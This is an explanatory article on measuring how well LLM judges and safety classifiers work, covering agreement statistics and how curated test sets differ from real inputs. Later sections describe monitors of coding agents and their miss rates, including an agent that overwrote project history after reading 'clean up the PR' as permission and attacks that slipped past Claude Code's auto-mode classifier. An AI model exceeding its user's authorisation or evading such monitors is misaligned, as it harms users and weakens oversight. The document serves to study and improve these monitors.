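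Because of that stability, AC1 gives a score of 0.95 to a judge that accepts every real change, but 0.87 to the judge that catches 400 of the 500 bad ones. AC1 may be a sensible way to measure whether two human raters read the same instructions alike, but as a score for a code judge it has the same weakness as percent agreement. So does PABAK, another popular adjustment, which equals $2p_o - 1$.

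### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Youden's J is the detection rate minus the false rejection rate, and balanced accuracy puts it on a scale where guessing scores a half:

$$J=d-f,\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{d+(1-f)}{2}=\frac{J+1}{2}.$$

On both sets, the code judge has $J$ = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Neither measure depends on the base rate, because both use rates calculated separately for the bad changes and the good ones. On a balanced set, kappa equals $J$.

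Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges this way. Their concern is with judges that compare models by how often each one misbehaves. If a share $x$ of a model's outputs is bad, the judge will reject a share

$$y = f + Jx.$$

A true difference between two models therefore appears multiplied by $J$, so with $J$ = 0.70, a 10-point gap looks like 7 points. Collot and colleagues also object to F1, a common average of precision and detection rate, because it ignores the good items that a judge correctly accepts. They object to kappa and alpha because those measures treat the reference as another rater, though this objection holds only as far as you trust the reference labels.

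In a simulation of 100,000 trials, selecting the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the one that best ranked five models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges were unusual, though. Their rates of rejecting good and bad outputs were both drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges rejected good outputs more often than bad ones.

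Real validators provide better evidence. Benchmark builders ask people to check pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examines whether LLMs could do this instead. It uses 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people. In 19 of these pairs, at most half of the people chose the sentence labeled correct in the benchmark.

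When asked to pick the better sentence, three LLMs agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, compared with 87% for a single person and 93% for a panel of five. But the LLMs caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs with an unsupported label, while a single person caught 47%. A validator that always endorsed the benchmark's label would agree with the majority on about 95% of pairs and catch none of the unsupported labels. Balanced accuracy ranks a single person above the LLM with the highest agreement. A rough calculation from the published figures gives about two thirds for the person and about 0.54 for the LLM.

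With only nineteen pairs, 9% to 20% is two to four pairs. In Tang and Qu's preregistered comparison, the best LLM method scored below a panel of three people, but the interval included no difference. The LLMs did much better on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, where they caught 38% to 46% of the 112 unsupported labels, close to the 50% that one person caught.

The LLMs' errors also followed a pattern that no single measure of agreement would reveal. Filtering with an LLM removes items that models get wrong but people get right. Among pairs whose labels people supported, ten smaller language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that the main LLM filter flagged as faulty than on those it passed. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the smaller models' scores by 5.6 points, whereas deleting as many pairs at random left them unchanged.

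Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it gives the bad changes as a group the same weight as the good ones. When there are 19 good changes for every bad one, missing one bad change counts as much as wrongly rejecting 19 good ones. Few teams would deliberately choose that weighting. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 83 of 1,000 outputs are violations. Judge A catches 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and Judge B catches 47 with 69. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, and they call it the better judge. But A catches only 16 more violations and raises 64 more false alarms, which is four for each extra catch. A safety team would probably still choose A, while a team whose engineers must investigate every alarm might well choose B.

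Even for comparing models, a higher $J$ isn't always better, because false alarms add noise. In another of their examples, 20% of outputs are violations. One judge detects 25% of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest, while the other detects 20% and never flags a good output. The first has the higher $J$, 0.225 versus 0.20. But how well a judge detects a small difference between models depends on $J$ divided by the noise, $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the share of outputs flagged. That ratio is 0.88 for the first judge and 1.02 for the second, so the first would need about a third more graded outputs to detect the same difference.

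And $J$ carries over from a curated set to real changes only if $d$ and $f$ do.

### Measures for scores

Some judges give a grade, such as 1 to 5, and then near misses should count for something. Weighted kappa does this by charging a penalty $w_{ij}$ whenever a person gives grade $i$ and the judge gives grade $j$:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}.$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the observed share of items with that pair of grades, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The penalty is usually the distance $|i-j|$ (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights).

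Suppose a person grades four changes 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge that is always one point harsher gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average penalty is 1 with either linear or quadratic weights. The penalty expected by chance, found by pairing every human grade with every judge grade, is 1.5 with linear weights and 3.5 with quadratic ones. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 or 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71, while ordinary kappa, which counts only exact matches, is −0.23. A report that gives a weighted kappa without naming the weights omits important information. Weighting also doesn't solve the problem of rare verdicts. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, warns that when one rating dominates, small changes can swing kappa widely, even below zero.

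Pearson's correlation compares how two sets of scores vary around their own averages:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The harsh judge's correlation with the person is 1, although the two never give the same grade. Spearman's rank correlation is also 1. Correlation is enough if the scores are only used for ranking, but not if a change needs a 3 to pass, because the judge then fails a change that the person would pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports the average size of the judge's errors and kappa at the pass mark alongside the correlations.

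The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) does penalise a constant offset. It is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

In the example, the variances are 1.67, 0.5 and 0, so the ICC is 0.77. The ICC has a weakness similar to kappa's. If the items are all about equally good, the numerator is small and the ICC is low, however careful the judge is.

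Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the grading scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs graded the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The ICC between the average human and average LLM score was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840 respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 works best overall, but its lead over 0–100 is only 0.013. Agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for MT-Bench answers and on the 0–100 scale for judging whether two sentences mean the same, though each of those results is based on 25 items.

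These data are stronger evidence that the ICC depends on the items than that any one scale is best. On the 0–5 scale, the LLMs' average error was smaller for MT-Bench answers (8.5% of the scale) than for sentence similarity (10.2%), yet the ICC was also lower (0.52 versus 0.91). The pooled ICC was 0.853, but it was below 0.6 on three benchmarks. A change of scale can still matter for a particular task, so a judge validated on one scale should be validated again before it is used on another.

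Some reliability coefficients depend almost entirely on the graded items rather than on the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed KR-20, which measures how consistent a set of yes-or-no criteria are with one another. It was 0.5223 for verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for reference verdicts with no grading errors.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

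Norman and colleagues recommend kappa or alpha as the headline figure for any judge. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. MT-Bench contributed 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers with human preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. For models that normally reason before answering, they turned the reasoning off or kept it short, so the results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

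On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third when the three verdicts (A, B and tie) are balanced. They write that raw agreement of 80% to 85% therefore corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

The arithmetic doesn't work. With $p_e$ = 1/3, agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67 = 0.78. To get down to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%. In general the gap between agreement and kappa is

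$$p_o-\kappa=(1-p_o)\,\frac{p_e}{1-p_e},$$

which makes it possible to check all three benchmarks, using a chance rate of one third for MT-Bench and one half for the others.

| Benchmark | Mean raw agreement | Kappa, lowest to highest | Mean gap, in points | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 0.38 to 0.51 | 38.6 | 8.5 |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 0.27 to 0.88 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
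| RewardBench | 91% | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10.2 | 8.8 |

On JudgeBench and RewardBench, chance accounts for nearly all of the gap. The gap is smaller on RewardBench because the judges make fewer errors there. On MT-Bench, chance does not explain about 30 points of the gap.

Most of the remainder probably comes from ties. Norman and colleagues' raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, but their kappa appears to include them, since they describe its labels as a mix of A, B and tie. On the same benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that including ties lowered GPT-4's agreement from 85% to 66%. At a chance rate of one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly what Norman and colleagues report for judges with 85% raw agreement.

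Ties account for more than half of the 36-point drop from 0.85 to 0.49, but their exact share depends on the order of the steps. Bringing the ties back first lowers the score by 19 points, and correcting for chance then lowers it by 17. Correcting for chance first lowers it by 7 points, and bringing the ties back then lowers it by 29. This is a rough check, because GPT-4 is an old model and Zheng and colleagues also counted its order-dependent verdicts as ties. Alpha gives another hint, because it drops below kappa only when the judge and the people use the verdicts at different rates. It does so for all 21 judges on MT-Bench and for none on RewardBench, which would fit judges that declare fewer ties than people do.

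When both measures use the same items, correcting for chance lowers 85% agreement by 15 points if the chance rate is one half, and 66% agreement by 17 points if it is one third. So MT-Bench doesn't show that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 points. The low kappas also don't necessarily mean that the judges are poor. In Zheng and colleagues' study, two people agreed on 63% of first answers and 67% of follow-ups with ties included. Those rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.5, compared with 0.51 for the best of the 21 judges.

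The study's finding that rankings change between benchmarks doesn't depend on any of this. Ranked by kappa, 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The abstract gives 14, but the full results give 15, which matches the kappa values.) Minimax M2.7 climbed from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four throughout.

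One reason is that all 21 judges fall within 13.5 points of kappa on MT-Bench, so neighbours in the ranking differ by less than a point on average and could easily swap places by chance. The benchmarks also measure different things. MT-Bench uses human preferences as labels, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on it, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. On JudgeBench, where one answer is correct, they score 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. The MT-Bench scores would therefore be of little use to a team choosing a judge to find bugs.

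*Position bias*, the departure from an even split between first and second answers, was largest in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It varied widely even within model families. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias of any judge, at 0.2 points. Norman and colleagues had predicted less than 5 points for three reasoning models, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was below that, at 3.8. GPT-5.4 had 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 9.4.

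Position bias can understate how often answer order changes a verdict, because flips towards the first answer cancel flips towards the second. Minimax M2.7 had a position bias of only 2 points, yet its *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which it changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, was 18%. The median judge flipped on 17% of pairs on JudgeBench, compared with 9% on MT-Bench, and GPT-4o-mini flipped on 38%. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 37%, even though its repeatability, measured by alpha across identical runs, was 0.98. A preference for longer answers was barely detectable in any judge, with correlations below 0.011 between difference in length and verdict. The position results matter when a judge has to choose between two candidate patches, but they don't apply when it looks at one code change at a time.

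### What to report for a gate, a total and a ranking

Whatever the use, a study should report the full confusion table first. Unlike a kappa of 0.70 reported alone, the table's four counts let a reader calculate every yes-or-no measure in this section, and use $d$ and $f$ to work out what kappa or precision would be at another base rate.

For a gate, where the judge decides whether each change goes in, a report should give the detection rate and the false rejection rate separately, with the counts behind them, and precision at the base rate expected in use. If a single figure has to settle the choice between two judges, each kind of error can be given a weight and the weighted errors added up. If a missed bad change is as bad as 10 needless rejections, the code judge's errors on the 10,000 real changes total 100 × 10 + 950 = 1,950, and accepting everything totals 500 × 10 = 5,000. If a missed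 bad change is only as bad as two needless rejections, the totals are 1,150 for the judge and 1,000 for accepting everything, so the team would be better off without the judge. An agreement measure can't settle whether to use the judge, because it doesn't include these weights.

When the judge is used to estimate a total, the measure to use is the share of items it rejects minus the share that is bad. On real changes, the code judge's rejection rate is 8.5 percentage points too high. The judge described earlier has no such error because its 250 misses and 250 false rejections cancel out, even though its balanced accuracy is only 0.74, compared with 0.85 for the code judge. If the team plans to correct the total with human labels, it should also report the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests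 that a judge is worth using from about 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2. The code judge's squared correlation is 0.49 on the curated set and 0.20 on real changes. A high kappa does not make the correction unnecessary, since Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores can still produce many false positives.

An evaluation that ranks AI agents or models should report $d$ and $f$ for each system separately, along with the share of system pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the labels. If the judge's error rates differ between systems, it can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose 5% of one agent's changes are bad and 10% of another's, and the judge detects 80% of the bad ones from both. If it wrongly rejects 10% of the first agent's good changes but only 3% of the second's, it will reject 13.5% of the first agent's work and 10.7% of the second's, and so rank the worse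 agent higher. If the judge compares outputs in pairs, the evaluation should also report the flip rate.

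## How curated sets come to differ from real inputs

A judge's measured detection and false rejection rates depend on which items people label, and people rarely choose those items at random. They seek out bad changes, discard confusing ones, add a few memorable failures, plant bugs, and then adjust the prompt until the results look good. There are decent reasons for all of this, but it makes the measured rates differ from the rates in real use, usually making the judge look better than it is and sometimes worse.

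### Base rate and case mix

If a curated set has a larger share of bad changes than real inputs do, but its good and bad changes are each typical of their kind, then only the base rate differs. The judge's error rates will be the same on real inputs, and the team can calculate the judge's precision in use from these and the real base rate.

*Case mix* means the proportions of easy, hard and different kinds of items within the bad changes and within the good ones. When the case mix differs, the error rates themselves change. Take a judge that detects 95% of easy bad changes, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist, and 40% of subtle ones, such as a bug that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. If 80% of the bad changes in the curated set are easy, the judge's detection rate there is

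$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 84\%.$$

If only 30% of the bad changes in use are easy, it is

$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.40 = 56.5\%.$$

Of 500 bad changes, the team expects the judge to miss 80, but it misses about 218. This gap doesn't depend on the base rate, because the judge would detect 56.5% of the bad changes whether they made up 1% or 50% of its inputs.

In principle, a team can correct for this with arithmetic too. If a share $w_k$ of real bad changes is of type $k$, and the judge detects a share $d_k$ of that type, its detection rate is $\sum_k w_k d_k$. The team could measure each $d_k$ on a curated set and combine it with the real shares. But to learn those shares, somebody has to find the real bad changes, including the subtle ones, and sort them by type. The judge's own rejections would give the wrong shares because it detects some types more often than others.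 In the example, easy changes make up 30% of the bad ones but half of the bad ones that the judge rejects.

Medical researchers call this *spectrum bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when a study recruits patients separately from healthy controls, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", so a test looks good on both. It cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies, in which such designs overstated the odds ratio threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive test in the sick divided by the odds in the healthy. If the odds ratio were overstated by the same factor for a code judge that seems to detect 80% of bad changes and reject 10% of good ones, its true detection rate would be 57%, assuming the 10% was right.

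### Balancing good and bad items

Balancing doesn't change the error rates if the team draws the bad items at random from all real bad items, and the good items from all real good ones, but it still raises precision and any score that uses precision. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM judge that the US retailer Target uses to flag poor product recommendations and search results. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, its best F1 (the average of precision and detection rate that Collot and colleagues object to) was 0.65 on recommendations and 0.83 on search results.

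The judge looks much better at search than at recommendations, but the two sets had different shares of bad items. The team had picked search queries to cover low, medium and high shares of bad results, and 40% of the search items were bad, compared with 18% of the recommendations. On search, the judge detected 91% of the bad items and flagged about 19% of the good ones. If only 18% of the search items had been bad, those same rates would give an F1 of 0.66, so nearly all of the judge's apparent lead on search comes from the higher share of bad items.

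Balancing a set often changes its case mix too. If 5% of changes are bad, a team has to label about 1,000 random changes to get 50 bad ones. Taking them from reverts, incident reports and failed tests is much quicker, but somebody has already noticed the faults in those changes. Subtle faults are therefore probably underrepresented, which raises the measured detection rate. Good changes that passed review without trouble are also easy to collect, and a judge is less likely to wrongly reject them than a large, untidy change that works.

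### Dropping items on which raters disagree

Many teams keep only the items on which all the raters agreed, because they think the others have no clear answer. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, scored a judge at Google with and without the disputed items. They collected 50 bugs that sanitizers (tools that watch a running program for errors such as the use of uninitialised memory) had found in Google's code. A repair agent wrote 20 patches for each bug. The researchers kept the patches that made the failing test pass, then randomly chose up to three different ones per bug, which left 115 patches for 48 bugs.

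The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the bug report, the patch and a rubric for that bug, which gave the root cause and a checklist for a valid fix. An LLM drafted each rubric from the known fix, and two engineers reviewed it. The engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting unnecessary requirements. Three of the authors then used the same rubrics to label every patch valid or invalid, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and discussed the ones they disagreed on. They agreed on 81 patches before any discussion.

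| | 81 unanimous patches | 34 disputed patches | All 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Precision for "valid" | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Recall for "valid" | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Detection rate (invalid patches rejected) | 83% (38 of 46) | 44% (11 of 25) | 69% (49 of 71) |
| False rejection rate | 6% (2 of 35) | 11% (1 of 9) | 7% (3 of 44) |

The paper reports kappa, precision and recall for the 81 and the 115 patches. The other figures are calculated from its counts, including the 14 of the judge's 22 wrong acceptances that fell on disputed patches. The paper treats "valid" as the positive class, so precision is the share of accepted patches that are valid, and recall is the share of valid patches that the judge accepts.

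The judge's detection rate for bad patches falls by 14 points when the disputed patches are included. Recall hardly changes, but it covers only the good patches. Nearly all of the drop in the other measures comes from the change in case mix. The share of invalid patches also rises, from 57% to 62%, but if the judge had kept its error rates from the unanimous patches, that rise would have lowered kappa only from 0.75 to 0.74 and precision from 0.80 to 0.77.

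The 44% is a rough estimate because there are only 25 disputed invalid patches, and patches for the same bug aren't fully independent. Its 95% interval is 27% to 63%, compared with 69% to 91% for the unanimous ones. The gap is still too large to be due to chance.

Many of the disputed patches had a right answer, which makes dropping them more of a problem. In 15 of the 34 cases, a rater had overlooked a requirement in the rubric. Another nine disputes were about needless extra changes, eight came from unclear rubrics, and two came from doubts about whether the code worked. Overlooked requirements were also the most common reason for the judge's mistakes (10 of 25). Dropping disputed items therefore removes many easily missed faults, which the judge tends to miss too.

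The full set of 115 isn't a random sample of real changes either, because all the patches came from one repair agent and 44 of the 48 bugs were in C++. The limit of three patches per bug also gives extra weight to bugs that the agent rarely fixed. The limit seems to have made little difference, since the judge rejected 45% of the 115 patches and 43.5% of all 504 that passed the tests.

The rubrics probably matter more. With the uncorrected draft rubrics, the judge's kappa on all 115 patches was 0.38. It still rejected 73% of the invalid patches, but also 34% of the valid ones. Even those drafts drew on the known fix, which nobody has for a new bug. So 0.57 is a fair figure for the use Shi and colleagues have in mind, scoring many patches for a fixed list of old bugs, but it is weak evidence of how well Gemini would screen new changes.

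How many items a team drops depends on its instructions and on the number of raters. In a pilot with 52 patches, Shi and colleagues had three raters each write their own rubric, and their agreement was 0.31 by Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. Three new raters with shared rubrics reached 0.66. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed human ratings of code summaries and of commit messages, the short notes that describe a change. Panels of three raters were unanimous on 30% to 64% of the summaries, depending on the programming language and the aspect they were rating. Six raters scored how well 400 commit messages described what changed, and they were unanimous on only 34.

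Krippendorff's alpha between GPT-4 and the human median on those messages was 0.41 over all 400 and 0.87 on the 34 where the raters were unanimous. But dropping disputed items doesn't always raise a chance-corrected score. When the same raters scored how well the messages explain *why* the code changed, GPT-4's alpha was 0.75 overall and only 0.58 on the unanimous messages, because the raters' scores there were lopsided, which lowers alpha.

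### Choosing hard or striking cases

DoorDash built a benchmark called DashBench for the AI system that reviews its engineers' code. It started with about 1,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and narrowed them to 105 that it could replay and where it could determine which findings were real. DoorDash chose cases to challenge a reviewer in different ways. Some have tricky diffs, some contain almost nothing wrong, and engineers later reverted or hotfixed others.

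In production, DoorDash can see only whether an author accepts a comment, so it had a good reason not to rely on that data. It can't count the bugs the reviewer missed or the clean changes on which the reviewer correctly made no comment. Authors also reject valid comments because they are in a hurry.

Tricky diffs lower a reviewer's score, while famous failures may raise it, because a fault that took down a service is often obvious once you know where to look. If a set contains both, you can't tell from the total score which effect is larger. The mix of serious and minor problems also affects how reviewers compare. DoorDash's production reviewer, which uses two Claude models in turn, found 53% of the critical and high-severity problems, and a single pass by GPT-5.5 found 52%. On low-severity problems, the production reviewer found 51% and GPT-5.5 found 4%.

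Over all 105 cases, the production reviewer's severity-weighted recall was 53.6%, against 30.7% for the single pass. Both figures probably overestimate the share of all problems that each found, because the denominator includes only problems that turned up during the labelling or the tests.

Some researchers select hard cases by picking items on which people disagree, which lowers the measured agreement among people and can make a judge look better than them. In one study, He and colleagues selected code summaries on which all three human scores differed, without using GPT-4-turbo's scores in the selection. On how fully a summary covers the code, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human score was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the humans was about zero.

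To see how much this matters, He and colleagues used two human raters to pick the contested summaries and scored the third as if that person were the judge. The third rater led the other two by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Selection alone can therefore produce a lead as large as GPT-4-turbo's.

### Planting errors

Real failures are scarce, so many teams create artificial ones. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tests how well 16 LLMs rate the severity of a coding agent's misbehaviour. Apollo, an AI safety company, took real coding sessions and had an LLM insert failures into them, such as an exposed password or a deletion nobody had asked for. A filter removed sessions that seemed implausible, leaving 2,904.

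Apollo states that the mix of failures reflects its own choices and not how failures arise in real use. That mix affects the scores, because a single judge's rank correlation with the reference labels varied by up to about 0.15 between types of failure. Apollo also told each judge which type to look for, a hint judges wouldn't have in ordinary monitoring. Another weakness is that the reference labels came from LLMs that were told what had been inserted. Two Claude models' scores correlated more closely with each other (0.93) than any model's scores did with the labels.

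The errors planted in curated sets are sometimes not errors. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an LLM edited scientific claims to go further than the evidence, for instance by changing "may improve" to "improves". Three people checked the edits, and a majority confirmed 246 of 288. Without that check, a judge would have lost points for correctly ignoring the other 42. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), an LLM wrote rule violations into 16 records of agents at work, and a reviewer had to amend 14 of them.

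An attack designed to fool a judge may be harder to catch than anything in normal use. An ordinary planted bug is more likely to be too easy to catch, because it lacks the circumstances that make a real mistake look reasonable. Some evidence for this comes from the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An LLM classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or that the user hasn't authorised. The classifier judges actions rather than code changes, but it has been tested on an unusual variety of test sets.

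| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Attacks that Apollo inserted into real sessions | – | 7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in a study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% |
| Out-of-scope actions in an outside study | 24 | 67% |

The first and fourth rows are from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the second and third are from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The last is from *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), which found miss rates of 80% and 92% for two competing products. The classifier changed between some of these tests and the kinds of danger differ, so the difference between any two rows can't be attributed to planting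 alone. The small sets also give imprecise rates. If 17% means 9 of 52, the 95% interval runs from 9% to 30%. In another comparison in the outside study, Claude Code missed 10 of the 24 actions (42%).

Anthropic's account of the real misses suggests why they are harder. In most of those it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", and the agent treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history. A synthetic attempt to post passwords to a strange website usually includes no request that could be mistaken for permission.

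### Using public or old material

Public test items are convenient, but they may have been in the judge's training data. OpenAI found that models could recall details of the official fixes for SWE-bench tasks. A judge that recalls the official fix has an advantage it won't have on new code. Old material may also make a judge look more reliable than it is, if the agents that wrote it made more obvious mistakes than current agents do.

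Public sets can also contain accidental clues. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that uses only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short runs of characters, and has no measure of quality. They had it predict which answer was labeled as preferred in pairs from public benchmarks. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Public set | Labels reproduced from surface features |
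|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

(The paper gives the range of 55% to 67% for five sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers and no pairs. There the predictor did only slightly better than chance.)

Removing one clue to the right answer can create another. RewardBench tries to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones, so that judges can't score well by favoring length. As a result, the shorter answer is the right one in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench does better by presenting every pair in three styles, so that style can't reveal the right answer.

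Counting characters and commas is therefore enough to agree with 65% of MT-Bench's labels, so a judge with that score hasn't been shown to do anything more. The audit doesn't show that LLM judges use these clues, and longer answers had almost no advantage among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. MT-Bench's labels come from human votes, so the clues may work there because people like certain surface features. But the predictor lost much of its predictive power when Chen and colleagues trained it on one set and tested it on another. The clues are largely specific to each set, so a judge that did rely on them would do worse on real inputs.

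### Tuning the judge on the items that score it

Most people improve a judge by looking at its mistakes, changing the prompt and running it again. The score on those same items will then be too high. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 100 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87% by luck. Prompts for the same model share most of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it grows with every round of changes.

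How much a judge overfits to the test items depends on how many options there are to choose from when tuning it. Nesen and colleagues chose the score at which their judge raises an alert by trying the options on the test items. When they repeated the choice for each of three types of recommendation, using only the other two types, they got the same cut-off every time. With only ten possible scores, there is little room to overfit. Adjusting a prompt leaves far more room, because it can be worded in so many ways. The wording they had adjusted for o3 reduced GPT-5's ability to rank good recommendations above bad ones from 0.84 to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

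Testing a judge on items its developers haven't seen shows whether an improvement extends beyond the items they tuned it on. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the auto-mode classifier, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it would previously have missed, and missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. The improvement therefore carried over to new attacks, at least of this sort. Anthropic warns that the remaining 7% miss rate "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". The 17% miss rate on real actions comes from a less independent test, because Anthropic had used the same 52 actions to tune the classifier's first stage and to compare designs.

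Even an accurate benchmark score may not measure what the team needs. Nesen and colleagues deployed a prompt that scored lower on their benchmark, with an F1 of 0.56 instead of 0.65, and detected 58% of bad recommendations instead of 75%. They chose it because its replies were easier for software to read and because it raised fewer alerts, which mattered to the people who had to check them.

The chosen prompt also raised fewer false alarms on related items, the most common type of recommendation. Related items made up 60% of a production run but about a third of the benchmark. The two prompts had nearly the same F1 on them (0.73 and 0.74). On substitute products, however, the chosen prompt caught half as many bad recommendations as the other prompt. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much a bad substitute costs Target, which F1 doesn't measure.

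### The same judge on curated and real inputs

Few studies score the same judge on both a curated set and a random, labelled sample of real inputs. Anthropic's first report on auto mode comes closest. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, Claude Code's checker wrongly blocked 42% of authorised actions. The versions may differ, but a hundredfold gap is hard to explain without a difference in the mix of cases. Most real tool calls are routine, whereas a test of authorisation needs actions near the limit of what the user has allowed.

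Anthropic doesn't have a detection rate from the same random traffic. Its 52 real dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they aren't a random sample and exclude any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Random samples are usually difficult to use for this because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 random actions contain about ten, and somebody has to find them.

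Nesen and colleagues' judge flagged 20.3% of their benchmark and 28.4% of 1,773 recommendations in production. The mix of the three recommendation types explains almost none of the increase, since production would still have had a rate of about 28% with the benchmark's mix. They attribute the increase to a broader catalogue, more rarely seen products and different candidate items. If the judge's error rates had stayed the same, about 36% of the production recommendations would have been bad, twice the share in the benchmark. But the production data had no labels, so it's unclear whether the recommendations were worse or the judge made more false alarms on unfamiliar products.

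### What curated sets are good for

Curated sets make it easier to tell strong judges apart. Suppose two judges both detect 95% of easy bad changes, but one detects 40% of subtle ones and the other 60%. Their detection rates differ by 20 points on a set of only subtle changes, but by only 4 points on a set where 80% of the changes are easy. The easy changes take just as much work to label and don't help the team decide which judge is better.

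Curated sets can also include failures that a random sample would almost never contain, such as deleted production databases, so a judge can be tested on them without waiting for enough real cases. Apollo Research could insert only 45 failures of the highest severity, because such failures are hard to make plausible, but that is far more than it could have expected to find in a few thousand ordinary sessions.

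A researcher who constructs test items can change one thing and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges, mostly small and cheap models, on pairs of claims that differed by a single edit. The judges kept their verdict after about 95% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 32% of the edits that made a claim go beyond its evidence. They changed it after 45% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", and 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". This weakness would be very hard to find in a random sample, where claims differ in many ways at once.

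Curated sets are also cheap to rerun. Running DoorDash's production reviewer on all of DashBench costs about $410, or $3.91 per pull request. Because the cases stay fixed, a drop in the score after a model update comes from the update or from chance, not from harder code. Dev and colleagues use 80 calls to a judge to run eight tests on ten items. One test checks whether extra blank lines change the judge's verdict. Sets that small reveal only large faults, and they write that agreement on small validation sets gives limited assurance about realistic variation in the inputs.

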